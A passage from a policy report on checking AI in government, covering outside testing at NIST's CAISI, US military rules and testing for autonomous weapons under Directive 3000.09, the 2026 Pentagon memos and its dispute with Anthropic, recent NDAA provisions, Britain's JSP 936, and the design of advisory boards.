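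There is a good case for keeping the decision with one official. Someone has to weigh the test results against secret intelligence that the testers may not have seen. A committee could argue until the time to decide runs out, whereas one official can give the developer a single answer, and Congress knows whom to question if that answer was wrong.

The proposal would provide less separation than promised. Only the testing would move out of the NSA, which would still help to write the standard and decide whether a model meets it. The research centres would be independent of AI companies but would depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". The outside report would be most useful if the director had to give congressional overseers written reasons for departing from it.

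Liu also recommends that NIST publish criteria, after public comment, for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. Partners would have to show a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, keep the model secure and log how they use it. A business relationship with the developer would neither qualify nor disqualify a firm. No such criteria have been published, so the government could give a commercial advantage to firms it already knows. An earlier partnership, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up in 2021, drew its first members largely from big cloud and security companies, and the agency's own advisers later asked for clearer rules on joining.

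This half of the plan is easier to support, at a one-off cost of about $2.5 million. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that drug and vehicle regulators already work with some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. The rules for joining a list can be made public even if the benchmarks need to stay secret.

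### Remedies and their costs

Multi-year funding protects a centre from a minister who dislikes its latest report. CAISI has little such protection. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the congressional direction for 2026, which gives NIST's AI research "no less than" $55 million but CAISI "up to" $10 million. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, the department could spend less on the centre without defying Congress. IFP also suggests a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. Such a foundation would suit fellowships, but it would be a bad way to pay for tests of the donors' models.

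Special pay scales would cost relatively little. Existing authorities let NIST pay senior scientists more than the ordinary federal maximum, according to IFP. Paying ten senior people $150,000 more each would add $1.5 million to the budget worked out above, or about 8%, before overheads. Their pay would still fall short of the companies' offers, but by less. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that research centres can also avoid the federal pay scale, since they have much of a private employer's flexibility.

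A fixed term for the director makes an early dismissal conspicuous. It could probably do little more than that in the United States, because the president now has wide power to remove agency heads. A statute could still require the Commerce Department to send Congress its reasons within days and to nominate a successor by a set date. Under such a law, the department would have had to explain Burns's departure in writing.

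Outside review guards against mistakes as well as pressure. The centre cannot publish its evaluations in full, because some details would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. But a few reviewers with security clearance could repeat a sample of the evaluations each year and publish a brief statement of whether they got the same results.

Conflict-of-interest rules are the most disputed remedy, because strict ones exclude the people who know most. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. A ban on anyone who had worked for a developer would have excluded CAISI's head of AI safety and much of UK AISI's leadership. Universities and intelligence agencies can supply good testers, as the EU AI Office and UK AISI have found, but these recruits may not know where a company's own tests tend to go wrong.

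The objection is strong against bans on past employment but much weaker against rules on financial interests. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, and he told the New York Times that the choice was "expensive". Selling removed his reason to favour one firm, and he could still use his knowledge of the industry.

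For other staff, a workable rule would require them to sell shares in any company the centre tests and not to work on their last employer's models for a year or two. This could leave a small team short of people. If two of a centre's six biologists came from the same company, only four could work on that company's next model, possibly with three weeks to finish. The centre can reduce the problem by hiring from several companies, or by letting former employees help design the tests but not score the results. Restrictions on what staff do after they leave should be narrower still. A long ban on returning to industry would deter people who plan to stay only temporarily, while a shorter ban on lobbying former colleagues would be a small burden on recruits.

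## Checking AI inside a defence ministry

A defence ministry can insist on seeing the AI it buys, so it gets access more easily than a civilian centre does. But it has more trouble keeping its checks independent, because the organisation that wants a system also pays for it, tests it and decides whether soldiers may use it. Internal checks work only if some officials have and use the power to delay what their colleagues want.

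The American arrangements are the best documented. An imaginary small drone can illustrate how they work. It flies to an area, searches for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds without an operator's approval.

### From proposal to use

The main rules for such a weapon are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target that an operator has chosen, or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" is not a specific group, so the imaginary drone counts as autonomous.

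| Stage | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The armed service's programme office, with advice from a working group | Whether the weapon needs senior approval |
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Design, test plans and a preliminary legal review |
| Development | The service's own testers, under the eye of the under secretary for research and engineering | Whether the weapon meets its specification |
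| Operational testing | The service's test units and, for large or selected programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Whether ordinary troops can use it against an enemy who fights back |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; the vice chairman | Test results, training, security and the final legal review |
| In use | Commanders and the service that owns the weapon | Whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for new tests |

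The directive classifies weapons by their autonomy and their targets, not by how bad a mistake would be. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attack, or non-lethal systems for use against equipment. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the exemptions are justified because such defensive systems have existed for decades and the ordinary process keeps them safe enough.

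A larger gap is that the directive does not apply to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to exclude platforms like Maven that suggest targets to people. Yet an analyst who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds may exercise less judgement than an officer who sends an autonomous missile against a known radar. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

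Testing has two parts. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the drone meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions while someone playing the enemy jams it and sets out decoys. DOT&E, which is not part of any service, approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes and for others it selects. If a cheap drone falls into neither group, as it may, the directive still requires rigorous tests, but the service largely evaluates its own programme.

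In the legal review, lawyers check whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. They rely heavily on test results. To judge whether the drone can tell a tank from a bus, they need its error rates in the places where it will fly. If the testers flew it only over desert, the lawyers have little basis for judging its use over towns.

Before a system joins a military network, an official must also grant it an "authorization to operate", by which the official accepts the remaining cyber risk on the department's behalf. The directive adds repeated cyber tests and protection against tampering.

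Once the drone is in service, its owners must keep collecting data and watch for changes. If its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they were when the senior officials approved it, the drone must go through both approvals again. Commanders may not modify it to avoid this requirement.

### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the ones that did had received waivers. Programme managers may also have kept a human in the loop partly to avoid the review, in which case the requirement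 still influenced their decisions.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the criteria for them, though critics sometimes imply that it is broader. A service that gets a waiver for the drone must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, but three senior officials from outside the service no longer have to confirm that the testing was good enough.

Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence law for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the law for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver, describe the weapon, give the reasons and say how long the waiver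 will last. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Congress may therefore not learn of a waiver until a month after it is granted, when the weapon may already have been used.

### Why learning systems strain military testing

Ordinary military testing suits machines that engineers can specify in advance and that then stay the same. It is less suited to systems that learn from data, which are hard to specify in advance and can change later.

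Part of the difficulty is the number of trials needed. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 failure-free trials support a claim of less than 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1%. The result for an artillery fuse applies to every fuse made the same way, but the result for an image recogniser applies only to conditions like those in the trials, as Maven's trouble with snow showed. A tester who wants 300 failure-free trials in each of ten settings therefore needs 3,000 in total.

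When a new model is introduced, at least some of the trials have to be repeated. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Completing 3,000 trials in that time would mean running 100 a day, with no time left to analyse the results. Simulation makes it possible to run that many trials, and the directive calls for it whenever feasible. But simulated trials include only the enemy tricks that the simulator's developers thought of.

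The directive also has testers think in terms of "operating states" and the ways a system can move between them. This is a sensible way to find out what has changed after an update to an autopilot with modes such as search, track and return. It is less useful for a neural network, which can treat two nearly identical images differently while staying in the same mode.

Testers must confirm that an AI system's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed" on new data. This requirement makes sense because enemies adapt, but each reprogramming produces an untested system.

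General-purpose language models are even harder to check because they have no single use. Under the Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, systems should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. A chatbot that three million employees can open has no defined set of uses. At best, testers can assess particular uses, such as summarising intelligence reports, and treat approval for one as no evidence about another.

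Directive 3000.09 requires tests of AI robustness but leaves other offices to work out how to run them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is fair if "protocols" means detailed procedures.

One practical response is to put the strictest tests on the parts that do not learn. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. Engineers can build a timer, a boundary and an abort command in conventional software and test them by conventional methods. These controls limit where and for how long the drone's mistakes can kill people, although they do not make it better at recognising tanks. It is much easier to prove that the limits work than that the drone recognises tanks reliably.

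### The offices that do the checking

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to speed up its use of AI. In 2022 it merged the centre with its digital service and its chief data officer's staff to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

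Directive 3000.09 makes the CDAO partly responsible for checking AI in weapons. The office issues guidance on testing this AI, monitors it and advises the secretary. But the office has also always had the job of promoting the use of AI, and since January 2026 its instructions have strongly favoured that job.

Congress set up DOT&E in 1983, amid complaints that the services were too lenient with their own weapons, and had its director report to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

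Some of the office's work may well have duplicated the services' own testing, but an independent tester is largely meant to do that. The services' test units cannot replace it, however hard they work, because they are not independent. A smaller office will presumably oversee fewer programmes, and cheap AI systems outside the big programmes are the obvious ones to drop.

The reorganisation also concentrates responsibilities in the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees developmental testing and co-signs the approval for an autonomous weapon to enter development. The under secretary now supervises the CDAO and runs a board meant to remove obstacles to AI, including testing. A conscientious official may manage all four roles, but someone designing the system from scratch would not combine them.

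### Speed and testing in the 2026 memos

That board comes from the AI strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, one of three co-ordinated memoranda from that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The memo (Department of War, 2026) adopts the principle that "speed wins" and treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute. The CDAO must report how fast projects deploy, and the department will allocate future funding mainly by how much people use a system and how it affects the mission.

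There are serious arguments for faster approval. Newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, so a long approval process can leave soldiers with the worse tool. Field use also reveals problems that no test range would. If an adversary deploys AI sooner, the delay puts American troops in greater danger, which test reports do not measure.

The argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and somebody will notice them, as with drafting documents or planning maintenance. It is much weaker for the use of force. The memo treats both as equally urgent. Its seven leading projects include a chatbot platform for all staff and a network of AI agents to assist with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

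Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, the board's power to waive non-statutory requirements could, on its face, apply to parts of it, even though the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The board cannot waive requirements set by Congress, including operational testing of major programmes.

President Trump's national security memorandum on AI followed in June, replacing one from the Biden administration. The White House's text, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and the official record both give the date as 5 June, though Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives 6 June.

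Observers disagree about whether it favours speed or restraint. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first. Klare sees new restraint, and quotes a clause that requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, across the national security agencies. Both describe real parts of the text, but the provisions for faster adoption are more specific. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies got 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can take on the most advanced models quickly, while the testing clause that Klare quotes names no office, standard or date.

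The memorandum also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS points out that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. A yearly review suits rules about a fast-moving technology, but 90 days is short for a document that has to satisfy lawyers, testers and five armed services. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline was 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

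### The dispute with Anthropic

Testers establish what a system can do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who decides what it may do.

Hegseth's January memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon issued an ultimatum, and the dispute grew to involve the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence (Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The "supply chain risk" label followed. Klare writes that by September the dispute was in federal court and many federal agencies were still using Claude.

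Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was at least partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" today, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in such a weapon, so the dispute was about whether to permit future use.

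Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. There is a good democratic argument for this, because officials answer to elected leaders and to courts, while Anthropic is an unelected company. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a tool if its supplier might object halfway through.

A weapon can pass its legal review and still be unreliable, for example by performing badly in fog. If the supplier may not refuse a use on grounds of reliability, the ministry's own testers must be able to. Yet the Pentagon asserted its sole authority while it was shrinking the office best placed to judge reliability independently. The "any lawful use" terms make the ministry's own checks more important as the last safeguard, but do not remove them. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that ran on Claude would still need testing and, without a waiver, senior approval.

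Better testing would not settle the question of surveillance. The June memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans. It still allows surveillance that the law already permits, and Anthropic wanted its own limit there.

The government has since tried to prevent a repeat. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, advises contractors that the memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. The memorandum also asks for models from several vendors. This second measure protects a buyer better, because a ministry with two working suppliers is much less exposed if either one objects on principle, although it has to test twice as many models.

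### The fiscal 2026 defence law

Congress passed the NDAA for fiscal 2026 in December 2025, a few weeks before Hegseth's memo. The act pushes the Pentagon to use more AI but also to check it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, suggests the department may carry out the checking provisions with less emphasis on safety than their wording implies.

Section 1533 is the most important of them. It creates a team, under the CDAO and with members from across the department, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also set levels of assessment based on the risk of each use, and devise a process for approving uses. This work could fill much of the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves for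 software that is not a weapon.

In *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) criticise Congress for setting no performance thresholds and leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They accept that thresholds in a statute could quickly become outdated. They also consider the timetable slow for a department that wants each new model within a month.

Their sharpest point is that the law requires the Pentagon to assess only "major" systems, meaning those that at least 500 people in the department use in a year. Systems still in research and testing do not count. The Pentagon must therefore assess a writing assistant with 100,000 users but need not assess a tool that helps 40 analysts choose targets. Users are easy to count, and a vaguer test would lead to disputes. Congress could keep the threshold and also count as major any system that informs the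 use of force, however few people use it.

A deeper problem is that the CDAO leads the team. It will assess models under the section 1533 framework, but Hegseth's memo makes deployment speed a measure of the CDAO's own performance. The CDAO could still assess models honestly, but a finding that delayed a popular model would count against the office.

Two other sections deal with security. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on cybersecurity and governance for all AI systems, covering risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks and counterfeit parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 extends security standards to contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and will bind them through procurement rules, which have more force than guidance.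 In writing the standards, officials must weigh the security benefits against how much the standards would slow AI down.

Two sections of the law deal with testing. Section 218 creates an alternative test pathway for new software programmes, to "enhance agility". Section 1507 requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests. Congress evidently wanted faster testing but did not trust the Pentagon to decide alone which red teams to eliminate.

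| Deadline | What is due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Section 1533 team in place | No public confirmation |
| 16 June 2026 | Progress report to Congress on section 1513 | No public confirmation |
| 3 September 2026 | Update of Directive 3000.09, under the June memorandum | No new text apparently public |
| 1 January 2027 | Leads for specialised areas, under section 1533 | Not yet due |
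| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of major systems complete | Not yet due |
| 31 December 2030 | Team disbands | |

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon met the June deadlines, because the law requires it to brief congressional committees, not the public. The same is true of the AI Futures Steering Committee that section 1535 creates, so a lack of public news is weak evidence of failure. A legislature that wants outsiders to help with oversight could require agencies to publish a one-line notice when they meet such a deadline, which would reveal no secrets.

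### What the fiscal 2027 bill would change

The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the next defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Both chambers still had to pass it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several provisions on testing. Section 212 covers DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Section 217 sets up a register of test facilities and regional test hubs, and section 218 revises the alternative test pathway. Section 225 requires corridors where the services can test small drones and train with them.

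The Senate committee's summer draft, which largely followed a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, would write the review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so that neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a 90-day rewrite could undo it. The draft also spells out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, which has never been clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and would create a repository of failures and near misses.

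The Senate draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon proposed cutting this office's budget by two-thirds. Giving the office a new duty without the staff to carry it out could do harm, because people might rely on a certificate issued without enough testing.

In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee instead told the Pentagon to update its own policies, and to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force. This scope is wider than the directive's and would include targeting software. The subcommittee also asked for quick revalidation after changes, a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models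 rapidly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate more rigid.

The House approach covers more systems, but a later secretary could undo it more easily than the Senate's. Both drafts include an incident repository, which is probably the most useful item because testers could learn from it how AI fails outside their test ranges. Negotiators often drop or reword sections before the final bill, so anyone relying on one of these provisions should check it against the December text.

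### The British alternative

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its AI rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, and applies to each system from planning to disposal. Teams must assess ethical and safety risks and match their effort to the level of risk. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its AI. JSP 936 would cover a targeting tool with 40 users from the start, whereas in the United States such a tool can fall outside both Directive 3000.09 and section 1533.

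Lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre review new weapons, as the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to do. The United States never ratified the protocol and conducts its reviews as a matter of policy. Britain rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This limit on autonomy is as open to interpretation as the American one, because what counts as appropriate depends on who judges the context.

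The British rules are also easier to change because JSP 936 is internal policy. No statute requires ministers to tell Parliament when they make an exception, whereas section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress.

Britain does have a stronger tradition of independent safety regulation inside the ministry, and it learned the need for this from a disaster. In 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. British practice requires military equipment to have a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe. The Nimrod had one, but Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the exercise as paperwork. The ministry then created an aviation regulator outside the operational chain of command, and this regulator later became part of the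 ministry's Defence Safety Authority.

The Nimrod team had the documents, the contractors and the sign-offs, but nobody with the authority to ground the aircraft had tried to prove the safety argument wrong. An AI safety case could fail in the same way, and more easily, because reviewers understand neural networks less well than fuel pipes.

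## Setting up advisory boards and steering committees

A ministry that doubts its internal checks can appoint an advisory board of outsiders to question them. The board costs far less than a testing centre and can start within months, but officials can ignore its advice. A steering committee of senior officials can act on what it learns, but its members are busy, and some of them run the programmes that need questioning.

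### Four designs

A standing outside board carries out a series of studies, while a commission with an end date answers one large question. A committee of serving officials coordinates policy inside the government, and a task force has weeks or months to settle an urgent matter. The table shows the usual choices for each type of body.

| | Standing outside board | Commission with an end date | Committee of serving officials | Short task force |
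|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The minister it advises | Legislature and ministers | Minister or statute, usually by office held | President, prime minister or minister |
| Who sits | Researchers, executives, retired officers | Much the same, with nominees of several parties | Deputy ministers, deputy service chiefs, budget officials | A few officials, sometimes outsiders |
| Meetings | Open, except for secrets | Open hearings, closed briefings | Closed | Usually closed |
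| Staff | A few, lent by the ministry | Its own | Borrowed from members' offices | Borrowed, ideally full time |
| Deadline | One for each study | One to three years | Often none | Weeks or months |
| Must the government reply? | Rarely | Rarely | No, since members can act themselves | Rarely |

A minister who appoints all of a body's members can also remove them. In early 2021 the new US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed the members of most Pentagon advisory boards, after the outgoing administration had put allies on several in its last weeks. Sharing appointments with the legislature protects a body against this, but filling seats takes longer and they are often left empty.

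People who set up boards and committees tend to overrate fame when choosing members. A chief executive can commit a company to something, but its head of safety testing will know more about how the tests go wrong and have more time to read the papers.

Most bodies need closed meetings, because a company will not describe a weakness in its model in front of reporters, and open ones, so that outsiders can hear the discussion and correct mistakes. A sensible split is to take briefings in private and to debate and vote on the recommendations in public.

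Staff matter more than the table suggests. Members who meet four times a year do not write reports, so a body without staff can do little more than comment on papers the ministry gives it. The deadline should also suit the subject, since advice on procedures stays current longer than an account of what AI can do.

The easiest improvement is to require the minister to reply to recommendations. A charter can give the minister 90 days to accept or reject each one in writing, with reasons. This prevents the minister from ignoring the report but leaves them free to reject its advice.

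### What the US advisory committee law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get collective advice, if they include anyone from outside the federal government. Its main requirements are these:

- The agency files a charter that states the group's task, its likely cost and how often it will meet. The charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute sets another term.
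- The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may have improper influence over the advice.
- The agency announces each meeting in advance, normally 15 days ahead, and lets the public attend. It can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets.
- A federal official approves the agenda, attends every meeting and can end it.
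- The public can read the minutes and most of the papers.

The Act requires a response only to committees that advise the president. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the president must tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing. Agencies generally have no duty under the Act to respond to their advisers.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to standing boards of outside members, but not to committees made up wholly of federal officials. Whether it applies to a task force depends on who has a vote. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders could take part in meetings without bringing the group under the Act, as long as none had a vote or a veto. The Act does not apply to a commission that advises only Congress, but it does if the commission also advises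 the executive branch.

The Act also exempts the CIA's committees. The director of national intelligence can exempt others for reasons of national security, and the homeland security secretary can exempt a committee by publishing a notice. Security agencies increasingly oversee AI, so more of the people who advise on that oversight may fall outside the Act.

Officials complain that chartering a committee under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act takes months. Some instead consult experts one at a time, which the Act allows. That is faster, but the experts never hear one another's objections, and hearing them is much of the reason for having a board. The Act also requires committees to be "fairly balanced", but the phrase has no precise meaning and judges have been reluctant to enforce the requirement.

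### The Defense Innovation Board's twelve recommendations

The Defense Innovation Board dates from 2016, and its first chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The Pentagon's leaders asked it to propose ethical principles for military AI. It spent 15 months on this and consulted more than 100 experts, including retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It held two public listening sessions and three expert roundtables, and received almost 200 pages of public comments. Although the board was subject to an open-meetings law, it could still work with secret material, and it tested the principles in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise.

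The board proposed in October 2019 that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles in February 2020, after the department had edited them. The board wanted testers to assure the "safety, security, and robustness" of AI systems, but the department replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". A system can be effective in the conditions its testers chose and still fail in others, as Maven did in snow. The department also dropped the board's explicit mention of "escalatory" behaviour from the principle about switching systems off.

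With the principles came twelve recommendations. Their fate is easier to trace for some than for others.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Adopt the principles formally | Esper did so in February 2020 |
| Create an AI steering committee under the deputy secretary | A working-level council in 2021; Congress ordered a senior committee, on advanced AI only, in December 2025 |
| Develop AI engineering as a discipline | Research programmes, with no clear finishing point |
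| Train staff at every level | An AI education strategy in 2020 |
| Study how AI affects deterrence and escalation | Hegseth ordered one of the two offices named for this, Net Assessment, dismantled in 2025 |
| Fund research on reproducible results | Hard to trace |
| Define benchmarks for reliability | No common standard yet; the section 1533 framework is due in June 2027 |
| Improve test methods | New guidance and software for testers, but deep cuts at DOT&E in 2025 |
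| Rank uses of AI by risk | A voluntary toolkit in 2023; department-wide risk levels still to come under section 1533 |
| Check that the department follows the principles | An oversight office, mostly unstaffed in early 2026 |
| Fund a university project on AI safety, security and robustness | No clear public record of one |
| Hold an annual conference on the same three subjects | Broader AI symposiums |

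The Pentagon moved fastest on the recommendation that needed only a signature, while those that needed posts, money or authority over other offices took years or stalled. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The DoD Inspector General had earlier concluded, after examining the chief AI office's strategy and policy work, that the department still had to act to govern AI effectively.

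The board was not responsible for all of the successes; Congress had separately ordered the education strategy, for example. But the board gave the Pentagon a lasting vocabulary. The department's ethical principles began as the board's draft, and in December 2025 Congress told the section 1533 team to check models against them.

### A commission that drafted laws

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to work out what the country should do about AI in defence and security. Leaders of congressional committees from both parties chose 12 of its 15 members, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Schmidt also chaired this commission, which had its own staff, published a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021 and closed that October.

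The commission got results by drafting legislation for legislators. It issued its ideas in batches timed to the yearly defence bill instead of saving them for the final report, often with statutory text that a committee could copy into the bill. Many of the people who received these drafts had appointed a commissioner, which probably helped.

Several of the commission's proposals went into the defence law for fiscal 2021. One strengthened the position of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by having its director report to the deputy secretary of defense. Another allowed the defense secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. Not every AI provision in the law came from the commission. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* also lists a new White House office for AI, which came from separate legislation.

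Under the enacted provision, the secretary "may" create a steering committee, so a secretary could comply without creating one. The direct reporting line ended in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the successor office down a level. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* reports analysts' concern that the move could signal less attention to AI and create new bureaucratic barriers. The government never set up a White House technology council or an academy to train its digital staff, two of the commission's more ambitious ideas.

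The commission's founders also left unclear how open it had to be, and it met in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. In June 2020, when the commission had been at work for more than a year, a federal judge ruled that the advisory committee law applied and that the commission had to open its meetings. The secrecy was harder to defend because the commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all compete for government cloud contracts.

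### The Homeland Security board

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Homeland Security to form an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and airports. The order based the board on the provision that lets the homeland security secretary exempt a committee from the advisory committee law.

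Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members to the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Thirteen ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. The rest came from universities, civil rights groups, think tanks, and federal, state and local government. Critics objected that the companies would be shaping advice on how to handle their own products. Mayorkas replied in effect that he needed the people who build the technology and those who run the infrastructure. He said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models.

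In November 2024 the department published a framework that the board had helped to write. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. This was a useful start because a power company and a model developer can each assume that the other has checked for a dangerous failure. But the framework was voluntary, and it came out nine days after the presidential election.

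On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of the US Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, saying this would stop the misuse of resources. The department's AI Safety and Security Board had lasted nine months. The decision also cut short the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation into Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

The decision closed committees of every kind, so the board's large share of company members does not explain its closure. Their presence did affect the framework the board produced, or at least how far anyone could trust it. Because developers helped write the framework and could ignore it, it is weak evidence that they accepted any real burden. Anyone setting up a board who wants company knowledge without this problem can invite company engineers to give evidence but not to vote.

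### The AI Futures Steering Committee

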